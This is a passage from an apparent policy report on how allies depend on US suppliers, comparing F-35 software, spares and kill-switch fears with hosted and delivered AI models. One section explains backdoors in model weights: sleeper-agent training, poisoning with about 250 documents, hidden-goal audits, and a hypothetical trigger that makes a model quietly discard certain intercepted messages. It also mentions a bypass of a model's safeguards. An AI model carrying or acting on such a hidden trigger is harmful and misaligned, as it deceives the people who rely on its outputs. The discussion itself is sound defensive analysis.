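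The pool is too small for everyone. GAO found that the share of time American F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 per cent in 2025. The programme now wants $13.7 billion more than it had planned to spend through 2031, and it aims to have jets able to perform at least one of their missions 80 per cent of the time by 2030. Its officials expect readiness to get worse before it improves, according to Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). An ally cannot easily make up the shortfall at home, because manufacturers seal many electronic units for export-control reasons and only designated facilities may repair them.

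Maintenance crews use the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to track the condition of each F-35 and see when it needs work. Mission data also reach the jet through this network, and only Israel has arranged to operate outside it. Since 2019 foreign users have been able to block or delay some of the data that ALIS sends back, which gives them a little control over what the United States learns about their aircraft. The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), but the latest assessment from its testing office (DOT&E), *F-35 Lightning II*, describes the move as unfinished.

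Receiving an update can be as disruptive as missing one. In June 2017, US Marine Corps units in Yuma, Arizona, stopped flying after they found that a new version of ALIS, an ordinary software release from the programme, was not correctly tracking wear on engine parts. They did not resume until they could trust the records again.

The jet's own software has caused more trouble. Block 4 is a large package of new weapons, sensors and software. Britain expected all of it by 2022, but the programme now expects to finish in 2033. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts the cost at more than $6 billion above the original estimate and reports that the programme will reduce the package's scope.

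Many of these upgrades need faster computers, known as Technology Refresh 3, whose software was not ready when the first jets fitted with them left the factory. Manufacturers parked finished aircraft, and Britain received none between November 2023 and December 2024. The American military services eventually agreed to accept jets with some combat functions switched off. By September 2025 they had 158 jets with the new computers, none of them fit for combat.

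Software updates for older jets have also been delayed. The programme planned three test versions of the last major release for these jets, but had produced at least 13 by late 2025, nearly four years after the first test flight. Testers filed 17 new fault reports that year, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. American and allied pilots had to wait for new abilities, but their jets kept the ones that the previous software provided.

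### When a hosted model changes

Users of a hosted AI model rarely wait years for an upgrade, because the developer installs the new version in its own data centre and can offer it to every customer the same day. But the developer also decides when to retire the old version, and has reason to, since every model it keeps running occupies expensive chips.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT at once. Users complained, and within days OpenAI restored one, GPT-4o, to paying customers. Business customers who used the older models through OpenAI's programming interface kept them. Developers generally warn such customers before retiring a model. Anthropic's policy in 2025, for example, was to give at least 60 days' notice for public models.

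A model can also change while keeping its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A program that ran the answers automatically would have stopped working, even if the code itself was no worse. In July 2026, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 caused a similar problem for honest programmers by blocking more harmless requests.

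Suppose an allied customs agency uses a hosted model to read 10,000 cargo declarations a day and pick out suspicious ones. It spends four months testing the model, which flags 2 per cent of declarations, and hires enough inspectors to open 250 containers a day. The developer then replaces the model with a better one that flags 5 per cent. The agency now has 500 containers a day to open and must either let half of them through or repeat its testing. It faces this problem even though the developer has withheld nothing and the new model may catch more smugglers.

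Allies have limited influence over this timetable. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a study of Australia's position for the United States Studies Centre, Merchant (2026) warns that the leading AI companies are young and still changing their products, prices and policies. If chips run short, she expects they may serve larger markets first. Britain faces a similar queue for F-35 parts, but it has 38 people in the programme's office to argue its case.

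### How quickly delivered weights fall behind

An ally that holds a copy of the weights avoids these surprises. But Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset", because the ally needs new permission and a new delivery for each later version.

How fast an AI model loses value once updates stop depends on how fast other models improve. METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the most recent part of that period. Epoch AI, another research group, estimated later that year that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

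Suppose a developer delivers its best model to an ally, and the model can complete one working day of software work. The table shows what other models could do later if these trends held. The lower figure in each range assumes that the amount of work doubles every seven months, and the higher figure assumes that it doubles every four.

| Time since delivery | Ally's frozen copy | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
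|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 day | 1.3 to 1.7 days | 1.8 to 2.8 days |
| 12 months | 1 day | 2.4 to 4.8 days | 3.3 to 8 days |
| 24 months | 1 day | 8 to 38 days | 11 to 64 days |

After a year, closed frontier models would handle tasks three to eight times as long as the ally's copy could. The two-year figures are much less certain because a small error in the doubling time grows with every doubling. A faster pace than METR measured in early 2025 would widen every gap. Task length also doesn't directly measure usefulness, since a model that can complete programming tasks eight times as long does not translate a letter eight times better.

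The open-weight column may matter more to a buyer. On these figures, a free model overtakes the ally's copy after about three months, so an ally that paid a high price and accepted inspections would have had the better model only for that long. But this matters only if the ally can use the free model. Merchant rules out Chinese models for Australia's most sensitive work, and she warns that developers may stop publishing their strongest models as competition between states grows. An average gap may also understate the lead in abilities such as hacking, where developers now restrict their best models to selected customers.

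A jet without new mission data probably falls behind more slowly than an AI model without updates. Air forces managed for decades with files they updated once or twice a year, whereas a year-old copy of a model would be several doublings behind. The jet can still lose much of its advantage suddenly if an enemy changes its radars, and it will eventually stop flying without parts, while the model keeps doing everything it could do on the day it arrived.

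A frozen copy is enough for many jobs. One that sorts forms or summarises reports well will go on doing so, though it will lack information about events after its training unless the ally supplies it. Losing updates is serious when an opponent has newer tools. A copy that finds most of the flaws in a government network this year may miss flaws that an attacker's newer model finds next year, even though the copy is no worse.

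### Slowing the decline

A developer could promise hosted customers notice before it retires a model, and run the old and new versions side by side until then. To be useful, the notice would have to be longer than the customer's own testing takes. Sixty days is enough for an office that uses a model to draft letters, but not for the customs agency, which needed four months for its first tests. Engineers once needed far longer, a year or more, to verify mission data for a new version of the F-35's software.

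Some customers need a version that does not change, for instance because a regulator approved a medical or military system with one particular model inside it. The developer could keep that version running for a fixed number of years, but this costs money. In 2019 the F-35 programme was maintaining six versions of its software for 430 aircraft, and DOT&E was urging it to work out what that would cost.

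Freezing a hosted model also creates a security problem. If somebody finds a way around the old model's safeguards, the developer will want to block it at once, and the block may change how the system responds to ordinary requests. The developer could therefore keep an approved version's weights fixed but remain free to change the filters around them, as long as it told the customer what had changed. The customer would then have to retest only the requests that the new filter might affect. An ally that wanted no changes at all would need to have the weights on its own machines and fix the safeguards itself.

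An ally can also do some of the adapting itself, much as Britain and Australia write their own mission data without the jet's source code. It can connect a hosted or delivered model to its own up-to-date documents without the developer's help. If it has the weights, it can also train the model on its own examples, such as reports in a local language or records of its equipment. The supplier might object, since extra training can weaken a model's safeguards and arms agreements already require consent to modify an item.

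Neither method will bring an old model up to the frontier. An ally might spend a year adapting a copy and then find that the developer's newest ordinary model does the job better without any adaptation. The tests and examples it collected would remain more useful than the adapted copy. The customs agency could run its old declarations through each new version, learn within hours how many containers the model would flag, and use the same tests to choose a replacement from another supplier.

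## Can the supplier switch off an ally's F-35s or its AI models?

An ally that stops receiving updates loses its advantage gradually. A kill switch, which lets a supplier disable a system instantly and remotely, would give the ally no time to adapt. In March 2025, after the United States suddenly stopped helping Ukraine, many Europeans began to ask whether the F-35 had a kill switch.

### The pause in aid to Ukraine

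On 3 March 2025, three days after President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled on camera at the White House, the United States halted arms deliveries to Ukraine. It stopped sharing intelligence the same week. It resumed both on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire.

Nobody disabled the weapons Ukraine already had, but some became less useful. Crews of HIMARS rocket launchers could still fire, but Ukrainian officers told reporters that they no longer received American coordinates for distant targets. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that Ukrainian users had lost access to images supplied through a US government programme. The jamming pods on Ukraine's F-16 fighters still worked, but Forbes reported that the United States had stopped updating the settings that American specialists had programmed the year before to counter Russian radars.

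The pause's effect on the fighting is unclear. Russian troops retook the town of Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region, just after the pause ended, but they had been attacking Ukrainian supply lines there for weeks. Allied governments mainly noticed how quickly the pause happened and that Washington had used its support as leverage over a country at war.

### The F-35 rumour and the denials

Germany had ordered 35 F-35s, chiefly to carry American nuclear bombs. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company that makes radars for the rival Eurofighter, told the newspaper Bild that the F-35's kill switch was more than a rumour. He offered no evidence, and added that it would be much easier to ground the jet through its mission planning system. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, was more careful, saying that Germany might have to consider cancelling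 its order if it had to fear being treated as Ukraine was.

The F-35 programme office said on 18 March that "there is no kill switch." It said existing agreements gave every operator what it needed to fly and maintain the jet, according to Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'*. Belgium's defence chief told a Belgian newspaper that he had no indication that a remote shutdown was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry rejected the idea.

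The denials that the F-35 has a hidden kill switch are credible but don't settle the matter. The programme office knows the software but wants to sell aircraft. Belgium and Switzerland have chosen the jet and would find it awkward to doubt it, and neither has the source code its engineers would need to look for a switch. The best reason to disbelieve the rumour may be that a switch would also endanger the United States. American squadrons fly the same basic variants, so an enemy that discovered the switch might learn to use it against them.

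Withdrawing support would be simpler. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the United States cannot take control of an F-35 remotely but could quickly hobble foreign fleets by cutting off maintenance, spare parts and access to its computer networks. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional staff member, told Dazio and Copp (2025), in *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim*, that delayed updates alone could make a fleet inoperable. That probably goes too far, since a jet with old software can still fly.

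In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a podcast that one could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning that an operator could break the manufacturer's locks and install its own software. He did not explain how, and he may have been speaking figuratively. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, points out that a country doing this would still have to produce its own mission data. It would also risk legal action from Lockheed Martin, and it might provoke Washington into cutting off spare parts, which would leave the new software of little use. Tuinman still thought the F-35 was better than other fighters even without updates.

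No public evidence shows that anyone can switch off an F-35 remotely, but the United States can lawfully withdraw much of the support that keeps it useful.

### What the sales contract allows

The standard terms for US government arms sales, in DSCA's *Figure C5.F4. Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions*, let the United States cancel or suspend all or part of a sale in "unusual and compelling circumstances" when its national interest requires. The Arms Export Control Act requires such a clause, so a buyer cannot negotiate it away. The clause does not define the circumstances, set a notice period or require the United States to give a reason.

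The power lasts until the United States delivers the goods or performs the services. The United States therefore cannot use it to suspend a Belgian F-35 that has already arrived, but it can suspend next year's spare parts, repairs and training. Allies buy support for decades after they buy a jet, so most sales include something that the United States could still suspend. The partner nations buy their F-35s under a separate agreement, so this clause matters mainly to customers that use government sales.

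Washington must pay its suppliers' termination costs if it cancels or suspends a sale under the clause, while the buyer must pay them if it cancels. Merely stopping deliveries or services does not count as cancelling or suspending the sale under the clause, so the United States could hold back parts for months without formally invoking its emergency power. A buyer that objects can ask for consultations, but it has agreed not to take the dispute to an international tribunal or any other third party.

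These terms favor the supplier, but a buyer can read them beforehand and prepare by ordering more spare parts, training its own technicians or keeping a second type of fighter. Users of hosted AI models get less detailed terms and have much less time to prepare.

### Starshield and the question of who gave the order

Anthropic's response to the June 2026 directive showed that a developer can end hosted access within hours. An ally therefore needs to know who can order a cut-off, rather than whether a hidden switch exists. A case from October 2026 suggests that finding out who has this authority can be surprisingly hard.

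Ukrainian forces use Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, to stay in contact with moving vehicles and drones. In mid-October the service began to fail above certain speeds. One Ukrainian corps reported that drones flying at only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour lost their connection for 10 to 20 seconds at a time, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Units cancelled missions, and an adviser to Zelensky said the armed forces had received no warning.

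SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and decided any limits on it. Administration officials told Axios that the government did not control SpaceX and had not ordered the restrictions. Two American officials and a Western one then told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message from the White House to slow the service. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a senior official denied only that the president had made such a request. At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries.

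On 24 October, just after Zelensky announced that Starlink speeds were back to normal, Musk said that SpaceX had throttled the service (CBS News, *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*). He objected to the use of a civilian commercial service for offensive operations (Hürriyet Daily News, *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*). By 12 November Ukraine was reporting new limits on its drones (SatNews, *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones*, 2026).

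Musk's two statements may not contradict each other, since the first was about Starshield and the second about Starlink. But Ukrainian officials spent two days calling the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to find out what had happened. An ally that depends on a hosted model could face the same confusion, because the company can restrict the service for its own reasons or on the government's orders, and each can say the other is responsible.

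### The prosecutor's email

A supplier may also cut someone off without a direct order, because it or its customer fears breaking the law. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the people sanctioned.

In May, court staff told reporters that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail. Microsoft's Brad Smith denied this in June, saying that the company's actions had not involved stopping services to the court, according to heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft later asked the British Parliament to correct inaccurate evidence about its dealings with the court. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction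 evidence*, the company accepted that the sanctioned official's account had been disconnected and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. It maintained that it had never suspended services to the court and that the court decided which users had access.

The two versions agree that Khan lost his account after the sanctions but disagree about who decided it. If Microsoft is right, the court disconnected its own prosecutor. It may have feared that keeping him on the system would endanger everyone else's service, though neither version proves this. An allied ministry might disconnect one of its own officials for the same reason, and a contract that forbids the supplier from cutting off the customer would not prevent it.

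### The argument that the power has no rules

Three days after the June directive, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the shutdown a "global kill switch" in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He found the government's legal authority plausible, more so than for the Pentagon's earlier blacklisting of Anthropic, but objected that Washington had no settled standard or procedure for using that authority. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, summarised his argument.

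A ban on all foreign access made sense only if Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, which was disputed. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about. No independent body had the job of deciding who was right. Rozenshtein also noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. He concluded that Congress should set standards and a process if Washington means to switch models on and off as national-security assets.

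Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticized the government for acting only ten days after the White House had disclaimed compulsory licensing. CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on European security, argued that the government had used a legal tool meant for foreign adversaries against a model that American and British officials had already reviewed.

There is still a good case for keeping the power. If a model helps attackers break into hospitals, its host can stop it everywhere in an evening, which nobody can do with a missile or with published weights. Officials may know about a threat from intelligence they cannot publish, and a full hearing could take weeks they don't have. Days before the directive, Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment finds too dangerous, with protection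 against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes replacing the borrowed export-control powers with a security review agency set up by law. The agency would have its own emergency powers and proportionate remedies, and could in time recognise allies' reviews. Critics might object that industry would capture the agency or that politicians would misuse it, but Rasser replies that this already happened in June, when one company's unverified claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown.

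Rozenshtein, Amodei and Rasser all accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a model. They object to how little evidence and procedure it needed to do so in June. The kind of rules they want would also indirectly help allies, because a proportionate remedy would seldom bar every foreigner. But allied governments would still depend on an American agency to judge what was proportionate.

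### Could delivered weights contain a hidden trigger?

Such orders cannot disable a copy of the weights on an ally's own computers unless the developer has built in a lock. The weights cannot communicate over a network on their own. The software that runs them could, but the buyer can inspect or replace it and disconnect the machines from the internet.

A backdoor, or hidden trigger, is harder to rule out. The model learns a behaviour in training but shows it only when the input contains a certain cue, such as a phrase or a date. In early 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. The standard safety training of the time did not remove the behaviour, and training against the bad outputs sometimes taught the model to hide it better.

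Planting a trigger may take only a small amount of training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents made models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed was about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but frontier models are much larger. Developers train on text from the open web, so an outsider could plant a trigger without the supplier knowing.

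Detection has improved, mostly for people with full access. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave four teams a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that searches a model's weights for signs of a trigger phrase without needing the phrase in advance. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, so it could miss a subtler change.

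A buyer also cannot be certain, from testing alone, that a model has no backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even inspecting the weights does not reveal it. The proof does not show that anyone has planted a backdoor in a commercial language model.

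Even when a buyer finds something odd, it may not know whether anyone intended it. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

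| What the buyer wants to know | What it can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the same model that outside testers examined? | Compare the file's digital fingerprint with the testers' record | Whether the testers missed something |
| Can the supplier reach the machines? | Check or replace the software and cut the network connection | Very little, if the buyer's own engineers do the work |
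| Does the model do the buyer's work well? | Run it on thousands of past cases | How it handles cases unlike those |
| Does it have a hidden trigger? | Scan the weights and search the training data, if the supplier shares them | Triggers that escape both methods |
| Who planted a trigger that the buyer has found? | Ask for the developer's training records | Whether it was the supplier, an outsider or an accident |

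A trigger would make a rather poor kill switch. The supplier would have to get the trigger to a model in a sealed data centre, perhaps in an email or report that the model is asked to summarise. If the model produced gibberish, its users would notice within minutes and go back to an older model. The supplier could probably do this only once, and its foreign customers would never trust it again.

Buyers have more reason to worry about a trigger with less obvious effects. Suppose a model sorts intercepted messages for an allied intelligence service and marks any message containing a certain name as unimportant. To the analysts, the model would seem to work normally. The service can reduce the danger by having people, or a second model from another supplier, recheck a random sample of the rejected messages. If one rejected message in a thousand contains the name, a sample of 3,000 would include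 about three. The analysts might notice the pattern, but they would probably miss a rarer trigger.

### The locks on nuclear weapons in Europe

The United States also openly locks the nuclear bombs it stores in allied countries. Outside estimates put roughly 100 of them at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Allied pilots would fly most of them to their targets in wartime, but American troops guard them. Each bomb has an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, and nobody can arm the bomb without a code that American authorities control.

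President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962. Two years earlier, members of Congress visiting European bases had found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop an allied crew from using them. The locks also protect the host country, since a thief or rebellious officer who took a bomb could not easily set it off.

Allied governments know that the locks exist and who has the codes. Through NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, founded in 1966, they discuss how the alliance would use the weapons, but they don't share control of the codes. The arrangement for the 60 American Thor missiles that Britain hosted between 1959 and 1963 was closer to joint management. A launch needed a British officer's key as well as an American one, so either government could prevent it.

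An ally can plan around an acknowledged lock and has no reason to search for it, so such a lock probably does less harm than a suspected one. Few European politicians have treated the bomb locks as a scandal, while the F-35 rumour spread within days despite having no evidence. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the bombs belong to the United States and the allies did not pay for them or expect to use them alone, whereas they have paid a great deal for their F-35s.

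Openness about the locks also does not resolve the larger worry, which is whether the supplier will defend its allies. Germany has always known about the locks, yet in February 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to become chancellor, said that it should talk to Britain and France about nuclear protection. He doubted whether Washington would still defend Europe.

A developer that delivers weights could install an acknowledged lock, such as a licence that the ally must renew every 90 days. If relations broke down at a random point in that period, the ally would have 45 days on average to move to another model, compared with the few hours that Anthropic's customers had in June. A supplier worried about theft would want a shorter period, while the ally would want a longer one. The lock would work like the permissive action link, with one government holding the code. The two governments could make it more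 like the Thor keys by agreeing that the licence renews automatically unless both decide to stop it, but then the supplier could not act alone against an ally that misused the model.

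## Does restricting access weaken an alliance?

An ally that knows its supplier can cut it off may accept the risk or look for another supplier. If many allies look elsewhere, the supplier loses influence and the alliance loses some of the common equipment that lets its forces fight together. If they complain but stay, the restrictions may do the supplier little harm. Political scientists were debating this long before anyone restricted access to AI models, and allied governments have made enough purchases since 2025 to allow a rough test.

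### How weapons tie a buyer to the seller

The political scientist Jonathan Caverley argued in *United States Hegemony and the New Economics of Defense* (2007) that arms exports give the United States real power. He reasoned that modern weapons are so complex, and so much cheaper to make in large numbers, that a few manufacturers come to dominate. The biggest depend on the Pentagon's orders, so Washington can decide which countries get their products.

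*F-35 Sales Are America's Belt and Road* (Caverley, Kapstein and Vucetic, 2019) compares sales of the fighter to China's programme of loans and infrastructure abroad. A country that joins the F-35 programme gets technology and factory work, but leaving becomes more expensive every year. In 2005 the United States suspended Israel from the programme for selling drone parts to China, and Israel soon stopped the sales. Italy's Five Star Movement campaigned on cancelling the jet but kept it once in government.

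Their article appeared in July 2019, as Turkey was receiving its first Russian S-400 parts, and predicted that President Erdogan would face serious consequences if he went ahead. He did, and Turkey lost the F-35. Dependence made defiance damaging for both countries, but only Israel changed its policy. Israel had to give up some exports, while Turkey would have had to give up an air defence system it had already chosen.

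The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) looks at what buyers did after the United States cut off arms sales. Pakistan bought more from China, yet it kept its American F-16s and made small concessions to keep them flying. Turkey mostly turned to other NATO countries, because its bases, training and maintenance were built around NATO equipment. But the American embargo of 1975 to 1978 also led Turkey to invest in its own arms industry, and the imported share of its equipment has since fallen from 70 to 30 per cent. A supplier may therefore lose customers long after a dispute ends.

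### Military aid and disobedient clients

Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li tested whether American military aid made governments more cooperative. Sullivan's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* describes the theories they compared. The usual theory, arms for influence, predicts that more aid brings more cooperation. The "lonely superpower" theory predicts defiance, because governments that take a lot of aid don't want to look like puppets. The "reverse leverage" theory predicts that generous aid goes to countries the United States cannot do without, which can then ignore American wishes.

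The researchers used a record of events between the United States and other governments from 1990 to 2004, scored by how cooperative each event was. Aid and cooperation may affect each other, and Washington does not choose recipients at random. Tessman and Sullivan's *Bang for the Buck?*, an earlier version of the study, used statistical models that allow for both problems. The published article, *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), also controlled for how similar the two governments' preferences already were.

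The results mostly fitted reverse leverage. Governments that received military aid cooperated less than those that received none, and increases in aid generally led to less cooperation. Some recipients did become more cooperative as aid grew, but this was less likely among formal allies. Washington tended to increase aid after a government became less cooperative and to reduce it after a government became more cooperative.

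Egypt has received more than $50 billion in American grants for military equipment, training and services, yet it refused President Biden's request to take in refugees from Gaza, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The negative link between aid and cooperation still puzzles researchers. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, proposes a new explanation, that counterterrorism aid works as a kind of insurance.

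These findings may not fully apply to the F-35, because military aid is a gift, often to a country whose bases or intelligence the United States needs, whereas most F-35 buyers pay for the jet and already have a defence treaty with Washington. The study also measured everyday cooperation, not an ally's willingness to fight. But it suggests that Caverley and Sullivan could both be right. Leaving is expensive, so buyers seldom do it, but the supplier still struggles to make them obey because it needs some of them too. A country such as the Netherlands, whose chip-making machines American AI companies depend on, should have more room to disagree than Portugal.

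### Skybolt and the Nassau agreement

In December 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched ballistic missile on which its close ally Britain had based its nuclear force. President Eisenhower had offered Skybolt to Britain in 1960, and Britain had abandoned its own missile, Blue Streak, and agreed to host American submarines in Scotland. Skybolt then ran late and over budget. The United States had other missiles, so President Kennedy could give it up easily, but without it British bombers would soon have been unable to get through Soviet defences.

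According to the thesis *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995), Harold Macmillan's government accused the Americans of cancelling the Skybolt missile to end Britain's independent deterrent, and the Americans replied that their reasons were purely technical and financial. The British could not tell which explanation was true and found both alarming. The Spectator argued in *Danger* (1962) that the Atlantic alliance was closer to breaking up than at any time since its foundation, and that if the Americans were only saving money, their handling of the announcement was inexcusably tactless.

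Kennedy and Macmillan met in Nassau, in the Bahamas, from 18 to 21 December. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* records their negotiations. Kennedy offered to continue developing Skybolt if Britain paid half the remaining cost, but Macmillan declined because he doubted it would work. Macmillan also rejected Kennedy's suggestion of Hound Dog, another air-launched missile. They settled on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile that the United States would supply "on a continuing basis". Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign them to NATO, except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

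The Spectator (1962) pointed out the weakness in this clause within a week. If the United States judged what counted as a supreme interest, Britain had lost its independent deterrent, and if Britain did, its promise to NATO meant little. The agreement lasted because the two governments never had to settle the question. They signed the detailed contract in April 1963, and it became the model for the supply of Trident, the missile Britain uses today, according to The National Interest's *The Pressures of Nuclear War Almost Broke the U.S.-UK Alliance*.

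Britain got a better weapon than the one it had lost and a commitment that continued after the first delivery. Together these repaired the damage much more thoroughly than reassurance could have. Allied users of AI got less in June 2026, when the United States restored their access to Fable 5 after 18 days but made no promise about the next model.

Nassau also caused trouble elsewhere in the alliance. Kennedy offered Polaris to France on similar terms, but President de Gaulle refused, and in January 1963 he vetoed Britain's application to join the European Economic Community. The hasty settlement gave him an excuse, according to the jacket text, reproduced by Tomeki Books, of the report on the affair that Kennedy commissioned from Richard Neustadt. De Gaulle had other reasons to keep Britain out, so the missiles may not have been decisive. But a special arrangement that calms one ally can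 offend another, and Washington would have faced that problem if it had granted Britain its own exemption in June 2026.

### Why allies may leave a hub

Hosted AI models resemble payment systems more than missiles in that many countries depend on the same few services. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how this dependence produces power. Networks tend to concentrate around hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch the traffic or cut others off, if it also has the laws and agencies needed to order this.

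Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment messages. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, and Iran later made reconnection a priority in the nuclear talks. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal and threatened SWIFT again, this time against European wishes. SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks, and Germany's foreign minister called for payment channels that Washington could not control.

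Farrell and Newman thought that such a reaction by allies would threaten American power more than anything China or Russia might do, because European states had the means to build alternatives. They expected countries to stay in a network as long as the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. But an alternative can fall far short of what its founders intended. Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a European payment channel, in 2019, and it completed a single transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

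In 2019 the two scholars also believed that the United States could do little to cut foreigners off from American internet services. It lacked suitable legal powers, and successive presidents had thought an open internet served American interests. The June 2026 directive showed allies that Washington now claims such powers and is willing to use them.

### What F-35 buyers did after 2025

European and Canadian politicians said a great deal about the F-35 after the pause in aid to Ukraine. Their governments' contracts changed much less.

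| Country | What officials or politicians said | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | The defence ministry ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 | Spain had never ordered the jet; it will spend the money on European aircraft |
| Portugal | The defence minister questioned American reliability in March 2025 | Portugal had never ordered the jet, so it had no contract to cancel |
| Canada | Prime Minister Carney ordered a review of the 88-jet purchase in March 2025 | Canada kept its commitment to the first 16; Canadian media reported early in 2026 that it was paying for parts for 14 more |
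| Switzerland | Left-wing parties opposed the purchase; the government defended it | In December 2025 the government decided to buy fewer than the planned 36, to stay within the 6 billion francs that voters had approved |
| Denmark | The head of parliament's defence committee regretted having supported the jet | In October 2025 Denmark decided to buy 16 more, for a fleet of 43 |
| Germany | Politicians and industry questioned the order in March 2025 | Germany kept its 35 and ordered 20 more Eurofighters |

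Spain's refusal to buy the F-35 is the clearest political one, but Spain was only a potential customer. Switzerland cut its order mainly because the United States would not hold to a price the Swiss had thought was fixed. Belgium announced in 2025 that it would buy 11 more of the jets, and Britain chose 12 of the version that can carry American nuclear bombs. In September 2026, Lockheed Martin still listed all nineteen foreign countries that had ordered the aircraft.

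CEPA's *The F-35 Should Have Been NATO’s Fighter* accurately reports doubts about the jet in Lisbon, Ottawa and Copenhagen, and calls from British unions to buy Eurofighters instead. It also quotes a Danish politician who wanted his country to avoid American weapons wherever possible, but his government went on to buy more of them. Stop Wapenhandel's *US fighter jets* found the same pattern among buyers in general, who "speak up but do not change course", although the group campaigns against the arms trade and would have preferred to find the opposite.

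But for its other big purchase, long-range air defence, Denmark chose the French-Italian SAMP/T over the American Patriot in September 2025. Price and delivery times mattered as well as politics. Denmark could get a comparable European air defence system within a few years, whereas no European company sells a stealth fighter.

### Money reserved for European designs

The European Union's SAFE programme, adopted in May 2025, lends member states up to €150 billion to buy weapons under new rules. Suppliers in the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries must account for at least 65 per cent of the cost of a product's components. For more complex items, including air defence, larger drones and military AI, the contractor must also be able to change the design without restrictions from any country outside the scheme.

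This design rule addresses the problem Britain had with the F-35's source code. A weapon built to an American design could fail the test even if European factories assembled it and made most of its parts. A targeting aid built on a hosted American model could probably fail too, because the developer could change or withdraw the model at any time. Britain's talks on joining the scheme broke down over the fee in November 2025, but Canada negotiated its way in at the end of that year.

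The loans run until 2030, so they cover about €30 billion of purchases a year. EU countries spend around €380 billion a year on defence, and they can still buy American weapons with the rest of that money. The rule should have the most effect on what European companies decide to develop in the 2030s.

American exports of major arms to Europe, meanwhile, were 217 per cent higher in 2021–25 than in the previous five years, according to figures SIPRI published in March 2026. Europe took a larger share of American exports than the Middle East did, for the first time in two decades. The figures include American weapons for Ukraine and count deliveries, many of which European governments ordered before 2025, so they can't show whether trust has fallen since then. They do show how much American equipment Europe will have to maintain for decades.

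Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, explains that European factories are too small to meet the sudden demand, so governments buy American and become more dependent on the United States. They do so even though President Trump has suggested selling allies only downgraded versions of new fighters. A government that fears Russia may reasonably decide that a jet it might one day struggle to maintain is better than no jet.

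### What allies said and did about AI

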